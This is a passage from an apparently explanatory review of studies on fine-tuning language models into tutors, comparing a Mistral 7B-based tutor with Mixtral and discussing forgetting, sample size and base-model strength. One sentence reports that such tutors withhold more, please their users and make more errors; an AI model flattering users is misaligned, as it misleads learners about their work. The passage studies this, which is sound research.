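The comparison with Mixtral does not show whether fine-tuning made the tutor less accurate, because the tutor's base model is Mistral 7B, which Fateen and Mine did not test without fine-tuning. They suggest that Mixtral's size helped it avoid factual errors. The results still look like the pattern in GuideLM, with a tutor that withholds more, pleases its users and makes more errors.

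The difference could also be chance. The four average ratings from annotators are consistent with a sample of 13 dialogues for the tutor and 12 for Mixtral, each rated by one annotator. If so, raising two of the tutor's correctness ratings by 2 points each would have brought its average to 1.23 and almost closed the gap.

It is still unclear whether stronger base models lose less accuracy. Shenfeld and colleagues cite earlier studies in which larger models and more pretraining (the initial training on vast amounts of text) reduced forgetting. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) reports instead that models pretrained for longer forgot more during fine-tuning, and that low learning rates limited the loss. Kaplan and colleagues saw the same pattern of forgetting in models of 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters. None of these experiments used the largest current models.

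The tutor studies do not settle whether stronger models lose less accuracy. GPT-4o lost less than GPT-4o mini when both were fine-tuned into versions of GuideLM, but in Lee Solano and colleagues' study the largest model gained nothing from the explanations that had improved the smaller ones. A strong model may forget less but lose more by imitating the training examples, because its own replies are already better. If a base model is right 97% of the time and its examples are right 92% of the time, copying them faithfully would lower its accuracy by 5 percentage points. The same examples would help a model that starts at 74%.
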